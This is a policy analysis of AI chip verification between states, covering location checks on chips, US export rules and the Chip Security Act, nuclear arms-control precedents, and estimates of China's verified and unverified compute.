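# Unverified AI chips and the limits of partial verification: how much of a rival's compute must be covered

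## Background: what verified chips show and which chips they leave out

Compute verification is the set of methods one state uses to check what another does with the chips that train and run its AI systems. The best-developed methods verify each chip individually. Some AI chips have features that let an outside party verify roughly where they are, and researchers are working on ways to verify what a chip has computed. These methods can't verify chips without such features, and any state with an AI industry today owns many of them.

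Suppose a state buys 100,000 advanced chips from abroad, each able to report its location to the seller's government. It installs them in registered data centres to run commercial chatbots and shopping recommendations. Meanwhile, its defence ministry trains a military model on 50,000 other chips, some made domestically, some smuggled, and some bought before chips had location features. The seller's government can accurately confirm that all 100,000 chips are in the registered data centres, but this gives it no evidence about the military model.

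In this example, the buyer state owns the chips, and the verifying state is the government that wants proof. A verified chip is one whose location or use the verifying state can check through features on the chip, a device attached to it, or inspection. Coverage is the share of the buyer state's total AI compute that sits on verified chips. Here that is 100,000 out of 150,000 chips, or about 67%, if all the chips are equally fast. The other 50,000 chips are its uncovered compute. Coverage can change while uncovered compute stays the same. If the buyer state imports another 100,000 verified chips, coverage rises to 80%, but the military project still has its 50,000 chips.

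### Chips, clusters and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) adapted for data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes them from gaming hardware by their massive parallel processing, high memory bandwidth and specialised circuitry for AI. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and its Blackwell chips belong to the next.

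A cluster is a group of such chips on a network fast enough for them to work on a single computation. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters to fit data, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months of constantly exchanging results. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same chip can do either, but an operator can split inference into small jobs and spread them over many sites, whereas training at the frontier works best on large, tightly connected clusters.

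Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Based on arithmetic speed, an H200 counts as one H100e and a Blackwell B200 as a little over two. The unit is rough because it ignores differences in memory and networking.

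The size of a training run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the fraction of that peak they sustain, times the seconds they run. Take 100,000 H100e sustaining 40% of peak for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The defence ministry's 50,000 chips would reach the same total in 180 days. A rule based only on cluster size can miss this. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the military cluster in the example would have fallen well below the threshold.

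### How a chip shows where it is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip. Faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS favours estimating a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel.

Verification starts with confirming a chip's identity. An advanced chip holds a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, in an isolated part of its hardware. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper partly from a vendor of location checks, describes how the chip uses this key to sign a challenge. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody can forge it without the private key. If each challenge is a new random number, the chip's owner cannot reuse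 an old reply.

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the signed reply. No signal outruns light, so the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after sending a message, and the signal went by fibre both ways, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan and the Chinese mainland are more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not there. Each landmark's distance limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

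An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer than physics allows. This suits smuggling control well, because a smuggler needs a chip in China to look as if it were still close to a landmark in Malaysia. However, IAPS points out that an owner with a private fibre line ("dark fibre") can make a chip appear closer than it is if the verifier calibrates on ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than light in fibre. A verifier may calibrate this way to get a tighter estimate. Assuming the fastest possible link avoids the problem, but widens the circle in which the chip could be.

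Estimates of location precision vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, gives about 50 miles, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. IAPS gives a range of 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. At most of these precisions, a check can identify which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, but even the most precise cannot reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

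Location verification would cost little by the industry's standards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says a firmware update would be enough because the chips already have the communication hardware. It also cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, but notes that the network does not exist yet.

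A harder problem is that the whole scheme assumes the key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract it. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in China could load it into a small device next to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, and the device would pass the timing check. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. IAPS expects that location checks combined with a central registry of chips would make large-scale faking impractical for most actors other than states. That may be enough to catch smugglers, but it is much less reassuring when the owner is a state with laboratories and unlimited access to the chips.

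A chip's failure to reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may have been smuggled or may just be unreachable or switched off. CSIS observes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### Location and use

A successful check shows that a chip was within some distance of a particular place at a particular time. It doesn't show what the chip was computing, or for whom. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, where the customer could be an American university or a contractor to the Chinese military. This problem is common because customers can rent chips in another country and train models on them remotely, without importing any.

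Location does give some indirect information about use. IAPS suggests that many chips replying from one area may indicate a training cluster, and their number allows a rough estimate of the model in training. By the arithmetic above, that number also gives an upper limit on what the chips could have computed in a given time, but they could have been put to any use within that limit.

Use verification would have to show which computation ran, for example which model a cluster trained and with how many FLOP, ideally without exposing the owner's trade secrets. No current US mandate requires this, and neither does the main bill before Congress, whose test is whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. The opening example therefore favours the verifying state by assuming that the buyer state keeps its military work off the verified chips. If verification shows only where those chips are,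 the defence ministry could train its model on them in the registered data centre and still pass every check.

### The American rules as of early December 2026

The United States now allows some advanced chips to be sold to China. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. According to the BIS release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce chip production capacity for US customers, that the Chinese buyer has export compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent third party in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

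None of these conditions requires a chip to report anything after delivery. The chip is tested before it leaves, and the purchaser does the screening. An H200 that reaches China under such a licence is therefore a known chip, with a seller and a buyer on record, but the licence conditions alone do not make it a verified one. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling these chips, and Beijing has set its own limits on who may use foreign chips.

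Nvidia also has location software called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as a free, optional tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a service that maps a customer's GPUs, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. The announcement does not extend the requirement to other kinds of customer or give a starting date.

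Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the signed self-reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell chips and their successors, the Vera Rubin series. If that is right, the H200, the older Nvidia chip that Washington will license for China, cannot send these reports. The H200 probably has the necessary hardware, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, which are from the same generation.

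The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The bill introduced in May 2025 set a deadline of 180 days, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. Its central requirement is a mechanism on exported chips that permits "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. The options include facility inspections, company attestations, and a signal that the chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the bill does not require any mechanism that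 could interfere with how the chip works, such as a kill switch.

These options provide evidence of very different strength. A company's attestation is only as reliable as the company is honest. A timed signal works even if the owner is dishonest, as long as the key stays secure. Inspection could in principle show the most, because a visitor can count machines and see how they are connected, but the committee's text refers only to "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict a visit can move incriminating equipment beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice for this reason.

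People have disagreed about whether the signal is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool for some customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

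In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold the Act and two other export-control bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott gave the last outstanding approval on 3 December, and five days later a senior House Republican released the text. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to a Reuters report (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act by name among the bills in the House's final version. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one seems likely to pass.

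One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time, China could not legally buy the Nvidia chips that already support signed reports, but sales of the H200, which apparently lacks that support because of the gap in Fleet Intelligence, could still be licensed.

### From smuggling control to treaty verification

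All of these rules exist to stop smuggling, but a treaty between states on AI would need many of the same tools. IAPS presents location checks as a basis for wider governance of AI. It takes the idea of a central chip registry from 2023 papers by Yonadav Shavit, on verifying rules for large training runs, and Mauricio Baker, on what nuclear arms control can teach AI treaties. A treaty that limited training would need a way to identify chips, a list of where they should be, servers that both sides trust, and a procedure for chips that do not reply. Export enforcement would test these at scale years before any treaty existed. It would show how often data centres that follow the rules trigger false alarms, and whether the keys stay secure when chip owners try to break them.

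The trial would not cover chips that were never on a sales list. Smuggling control starts from such a list, which records each chip's serial number, purchaser and approved destination. A violation occurs when a listed chip goes missing or turns up elsewhere. A treaty claim is about a whole state, for example that nobody there trained a military model above a certain size, so training on unlisted chips could also break it.

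China makes some unverified chips itself, and others are smuggled in, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026, according to Faisal. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year before chips must carry a security mechanism when exported or transferred, so it would not cover chips that a buyer installed earlier and never moves. An export official can fairly treat most of this hardware as outside their job, since a Chinese chip running in a Chinese data centre breaks no American export rule, but a treaty inspector would have to ask how many such chips there are and what they are doing.

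## Stating the claim and the size of violation that matters

Whether the defence ministry's 50,000 unverified chips matter depends on what the verifying state wants to know. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) points out that negotiators design monitoring around a particular treaty's limits, and that the same monitoring may be useless for a different treaty. Location checks suit export control, which is concerned with whether a listed chip has gone missing. Before relying on them for anything else, a government should write down the claim it wants to verify and decide how large a breach would matter.

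### How much coverage a claim needs

Some claims are about particular chips. "These 100,000 chips are in the registered data centres" needs only location verification, while "this company trained this model on this cluster" needs use verification. For both, the verifying state examines those chips and can ignore the rest. If the buyer state's unverified stock grew from 50,000 chips to 5 million, coverage would fall from 67% to 2%, but the evidence for both claims would be just as good. The same is true of a negative claim limited to particular chips, such as "nobody trained a military model on these 100,000".

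A state can prove that it did at least a certain amount of something using only the chips that did it. Suppose the buyer state promises to keep 20,000 chips running safety tests. It can run the tests on 20,000 verified chips and prove what they computed, and nothing that happens elsewhere can make the claim false. A promise to use "at least 20% of our compute" is different because it is also a claim about the total. The 20,000 chips are 20% of the verified chips, 13% of the 150,000 the state really has, and an unknown share if it might have more.

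An absence claim is much more demanding. Suppose the claim is that nobody in the country carried out a training run above 3 × 10^26 FLOP last year, and use verification works perfectly on all 100,000 verified chips and finds no such run. The other 50,000 chips could still have completed two such runs in a row, at about 180 days each, so perfect evidence about two-thirds of the chips leaves the claim unsupported. The verifying state can safely ignore some chips, since 5,000 unverified ones could not have reached the threshold within the year. How many it can ignore depends on the threshold and on how long a run may last.

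Claims about a state's total have the same problem. If the buyer state says it owns no more than 150,000 chips and 100,000 have been verified, the count shows that it has at least 100,000 but sets no upper limit. Only a search for further chips that finds none can establish an upper limit.

Negotiators can make an absence claim easier to verify by narrowing its wording, sometimes without noticing what they have given up. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size "performed by covered chips". If "covered" means every advanced chip in the country, each side has to verify a full absence claim. If it means only the chips that verification can reach, a run on the defence ministry's 50,000 chips would not break the agreement.

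### The four subgoals

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper whose lead author is at the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from a declaration. The buyer state reports its large clusters and what it runs on them, using technology that keeps its models and code confidential. They define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The verifying state then has four subgoals, numbered 1.A to 2.B.

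| Subgoal | What the verifying state must establish | What verified exports can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared jobs are what their owners say they are | Use verification can confirm this for jobs on the exported chips |
| 1.B | Declared jobs obey the rules | Tests of the models, data and code can confirm this for the same jobs |
| 2.A | Declared clusters ran no other large jobs | Use verification can account for the exported chips' time |
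| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Nothing about chips outside the scheme |

Subgoal 1.A concerns an owner who describes a training run falsely, while 1.B concerns one who describes it truthfully but hopes nobody notices that the training data included prohibited biological sequences. Subgoal 2.A mostly involves comparing the declared compute with what the chips could have done. At normal efficiency, 100,000 chips can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the declared jobs add up to only 2.4 × 10^26, the owner has to explain the remaining 6 × 10^25, which could reflect idle time or an undeclared job.

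If the verifying state achieves all four subgoals, it follows logically that nobody in the buyer state used large-scale compute in a forbidden way. In practice each one comes with a probability, and Baker and colleagues argue that the whole scheme is about as good as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the verifying state would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, an unreported job on a declared cluster 90% of the time, and an undeclared cluster 20% of the time. A cheating state would build the undeclared cluster, and the chance of catching it would be 20%. Improving the other checks to 99% would not change that. (A state could also split a violation, doing part of it on declared chips and part on hidden ones. To allow for this, the paper suggests using a lower threshold for each subgoal, for example half the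 size of violation that the agreement forbids.)

Verified exports can help with 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, but only for the exported chips and only if the verifying state can check how those chips are used. Location checks achieve much less, because from them the verifying state learns only which chips a declared cluster contains, and so how much computation the owner has to account for. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around on-chip use verification until researchers make substantial progress on it.

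Location checks contribute a little to 2.B by showing that the exported chips have not joined an undeclared cluster. But neither location checks nor use verification on those chips provides evidence about clusters built from other chips, such as the defence ministry's.

Some rules don't need all four subgoals. In an appendix on narrower rules, Baker and colleagues consider positive rules, which require someone to do something rather than refrain from it. For example, a rule might require an AI company to run the model it claims to run, not a cheaper one. Such a rule needs only subgoal 1.A, so verified exports could be enough.

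A cap on how much compute a state owns may be the hardest rule to verify for a state that relies on verified exports, even though it looks like the simplest. Verifying it takes only a declaration of ownership and 2.B, since it makes no difference what the chips are doing. The whole claim therefore depends on 2.B, the one subgoal that verified exports barely help with.

A ban on certain kinds of training falls in between. The verifying state does not need to check exactly what every inference chip is doing if it knows how much compute goes to training and how much to other purposes. Cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs, or owners could lock some chips into small groups that are impractical for training. Inspectors could then concentrate on the compute used for training. These shortcuts reduce the work of checking declared chips, but the verifying state would still have to look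 for hidden clusters.

### What nuclear inspectors can conclude

Baker and colleagues based their subgoals on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA distinguishes between verifying that a state's declaration is correct and verifying that it is complete. It also has decades of experience with partial coverage.

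In India, Israel and Pakistan, IAEA safeguards (its inspections and accounting checks) apply only to particular facilities and materials. India's nuclear deal with the United States works this way. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items in these countries "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It drew a similar conclusion about selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of these eight countries have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does too. The IAEA's conclusions are compatible with this because they cover only the safeguarded facilities and materials.

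Most other states have to declare all of their nuclear material, but for a long time inspections did not cover all of it in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, most notoriously in Iraq. Governments responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Inspectors choose those sites partly from tips from national intelligence agencies. With that access, the IAEA can look for undeclared material and activities, and in some states it has concluded that there are none.

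According to Baker, this stronger system has had no known major failures. The record is encouraging but limited, because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

Location-verified exports resemble the arrangements in India, Israel and Pakistan. The verifying state could conclude at most that the chips it checked stayed where they were supposed to be. A chip agreement comparable to the Additional Protocol would also require the buyer state to declare its domestic, smuggled and older chips, and would give inspectors some way to investigate undeclared sites.

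Partial coverage can still be a reasonable place to start. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that IAEA inspections began with research reactors before extending to every nuclear facility in a state.

### How large a hidden violation has to be

No inspector can prove that a country contains no hidden chips, so the verifying state has to decide how large a hidden violation must be to be serious. American officials faced the same question with missiles. In December 1987, a week after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said in a speech that the test was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the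 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of ruling this out, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right in America. But he thought hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. He also told the Senate that a secret force would become less and less reliable without flight tests, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report from the time.

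Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, had used a similar argument to defend an earlier missile treaty, SALT II. He called it a "double bind", as SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a book chapter from the 1980s, recounts. Cheating on a scale small enough to hide would not be worth the risk, and cheating on a scale large enough to matter would be visible in time. The argument works if

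largest violation that could stay hidden < smallest violation that matters.

The opening example fails this condition for a rule against secret training runs above 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the 50,000 unverified chips can reach that threshold in half a year.

The left-hand side is often hard to estimate, even for experts with satellites. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, its main missile in the banned class. A newspaper clipping in the same CIA file describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the treaty left Moscow with a substantial covert force beyond those 650. Senior officials reportedly asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate.

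Nitze's reasoning applies only partly to chips. A hidden cluster needs power, cooling and staff, which outsiders may notice. However, its owner can test a model inside the same building, which is much less conspicuous than launching a missile. The model doesn't deteriorate in storage, although newer models may overtake it. The verifying state may also have little time to respond. Daley observes that if it discovers a forbidden run only after the owner has trained and copied the model, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". A hidden cluster of 50,000 chips needs 180 days to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 500,000 would be easier to find, but needs only 18 days.

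### Why deeper limits need more inspection

The size of violation that matters also depends on how strict the agreement is. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the president's science advisory committee, explained why in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He imagined an agreement that let each superpower keep 200 missiles in hardened silos. By his calculation, an attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. It would therefore have to build 800 in secret, and Wiesner thought inspection would not have to be very intensive to detect that.

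If the agreement allowed only 20 missiles each and the same five-to-one ratio held, an attacker would need to hide only 80. If the agreement banned missiles altogether, a handful of hidden ones could be decisive. Wiesner concluded that negotiators could choose a force level to suit the amount of inspection both sides would tolerate, then lower it as inspection improved. TIME's *A New Approach to Arms Control* attributes the same logic to the arms talks of the Johnson and Nixon years, in which negotiators aimed for ceilings so high that only a violation too large to hide could upset the balance.

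The argument carries over well to compute. If two states each agree to own at most 1 million H100e, a hidden 50,000 gives the cheater an extra 5%. If the cap is 100,000, the same hidden cluster gives an extra 50%. If they agree to stop large training runs entirely, the hidden cluster may be the only one still doing them. A pause in AI development would therefore need much better verification than a generous cap, even though a pause is easier to state.

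Wiesner also pointed out that inspectors don't need to find every hidden weapon. If the other side has a substantial number, a good chance of finding one or a few is enough. Say a state hides missiles at 40 sites, and inspectors have an independent 5% chance of discovering each. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. This helps less with chips if their owner can put all 50,000 in one place.

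### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA has official figures for the smallest violation that matters. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the figures are 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. The figures allow for the material a state would lose in processing and manufacture, so they are not the same as critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

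The IAEA also wants inspectors to aim to detect a diversion in roughly the time it would take to turn the material into weapon components, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They estimate this time pessimistically, assuming that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made all the other parts of the bomb. The usual goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Longer times may be acceptable in states where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared activities.

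A chip agreement could copy this structure. The significant quantity would be a number of FLOP, and the deadline would be the time a hidden cluster would need to perform them. An equally pessimistic verifying state would assume that the data, code and engineers are ready, and count the time from when the chips start running.

The threshold is hard to choose. The IAEA's figures are conventions, but they have a basis in physics, because a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass. Chips have no equivalent minimum. Half as many chips take about twice as long, so 5,000 of them could reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about five years, which is impractical but not impossible. Baker and colleagues generally define large-scale as "thousands" of chips, but say that a practical threshold might be hundreds of thousands. A negotiator could defend either figure, though over 90 days 5,000 chips can do about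 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 500,000 can do a hundred times as much.

The number also goes out of date. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halved every year. After two years, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take 7.5 × 10^25. The 50,000 hidden chips could train it in 45 days, or 12,500 chips could train it in 180. This run would be legal under the original threshold. If negotiators lowered the threshold to match, clusters a quarter of the size would count as violations, and the verifying state would need to cover more of the chips.

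Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely under these conditions. They suggest using verification to watch activity near the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Which way the threshold should move therefore depends on what a government fears. If it fears a specific capability, such as help designing biological weapons, it has to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. But a government that mainly fears falling behind can raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow, and may be able to ignore clusters that would have worried it a few years earlier.

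For some claims, no threshold on training compute will work. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer questions, without a new training run. Baker and colleagues say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Inspectors could, at least in principle, check a claim that the buyer state has trained no large military model, but to check a claim that its armed forces make no use of AI, they would have to rule out clusters too small for any of these methods to find.

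### Choosing how much doubt to accept

Even with an agreed threshold, the verifying state must decide how confident it needs to be that it would catch a violation. This decision was central to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in reply to an American suggestion of 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in spies.

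Nikita Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections in a letter to John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three. Kennedy's own officials could not agree on how many they needed, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

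A made-up example shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose there are 70 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections give them a 20% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven give them a 42% chance. (Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors.) According to SIPRI's chapter, there is no objective way to decide whether a government should insist on something like a 90% chance of detection or whether 30% would be enough to deter cheating. Three inspections would meet neither standard, and seven would meet only the 30% one.

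Daley describes both sides' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Woolf likewise says that evaluation, the step of verification in which leaders decide whether the evidence shows compliance, is essentially political.

SIPRI distinguishes three American attitudes to such evidence, and each would lead to a different view of a small undeclared cluster. The "substantive" school, which includes Brown's double bind, would ask whether the cluster could affect the balance of power. The "legalistic" school would object to a cluster of any size, because a state that breaks small rules may break large ones. The "metaphysical" school would want proof that no such cluster exists. Its slogan was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which is true by definition, so no amount of inspection could refute it. Covering 99% of a rival's chips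 will not satisfy a government that takes this last position.

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Western negotiators in Moscow that he would not allow any inspections. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* records that the negotiators then proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The resulting treaty covered those three environments but not underground tests. Both superpowers complied with it, and both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An agreement limited to verified chips would similarly leave out training runs on all other chips.

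## Counting the chips inside and outside verification

A US-China agreement that covered only verified chips would currently leave out almost all of China's. At the end of 2025, China owned roughly 1.9 million H100e of AI chips, and there is no public evidence that any outside party could verify the location or use of a significant share of them.

Analysts can't reach this figure by adding up data centres, because too few are publicly known. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists large clusters individually, covers an estimated 10–20% of global capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on China as a lower bound because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The better estimates track chips through the channels that supply China. The two main estimates are Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI, and ChinaTalk's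 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Both usually compare chips at 8-bit precision.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest channel to count because the sellers are listed companies that publish their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has about 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed, so together they come to 224,000 H100e. The H800, which Nvidia sold to China until the rules tightened in October 2023, adds 116,000. Older Nvidia chips and a small number from AMD make up the rest.

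H100e understates the H20's value for inference, because the H20 has unusually fast memory and may serve a finished model better than an H100. The unit also doesn't show how many devices an inspector would have to track, since these 460,000 H100e are spread over nearly 2 million chips.

None of these chips is known to report its location. They all predate Blackwell, the first generation on which Nvidia reportedly supports signed reports.

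### Domestic production and dies made abroad

Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, from roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Nine smaller companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, supplied the other 200,000 or so. The unit counts come largely from company reports. The chips' speed in practice is less certain, since few outsiders have tested them.

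Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. The piece of silicon that does a chip's computing is called a die, and in 2024 Huawei used a front company to buy dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the total at more than two million. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the Ascend chips above would have needed about 1.9 million. TSMC could therefore have made most of the dies in them, even allowing for losses in assembly. The domestic figure already includes chips made with TSMC dies, so adding them again would double-count them. The verifying state also has little evidence for tracing these dies, because TSMC's records could show how many it sold but not which finished chips contain them.

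The main limit on Huawei's output is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted this bottleneck. Epoch AI's latest study of Huawei, updated in September 2026, estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. That would be more in one year than in all its previous production. The study divides the 2026 chips by the memory they use:

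| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, which Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before US controls took effect or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Adjusted for the speed of each model, chips with foreign HBM provide about two-fifths of the year's compute. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM, it could still be making about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand.

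Most writing on these numbers compares Huawei with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 would amount to only 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and Epoch's estimate is slightly lower. This comparison matters a great deal for competition between the United States and China, but much less for verification, which depends on how much compute a state could hide. An output of 880,000 H100e would be enough for more than 17 clusters the size of the defence ministry's 50,000-chip cluster.

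### Smuggled chips

The most detailed study of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's compute, and at the top of the interval smuggled chips would make up the majority. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so the study estimates the total at both points.

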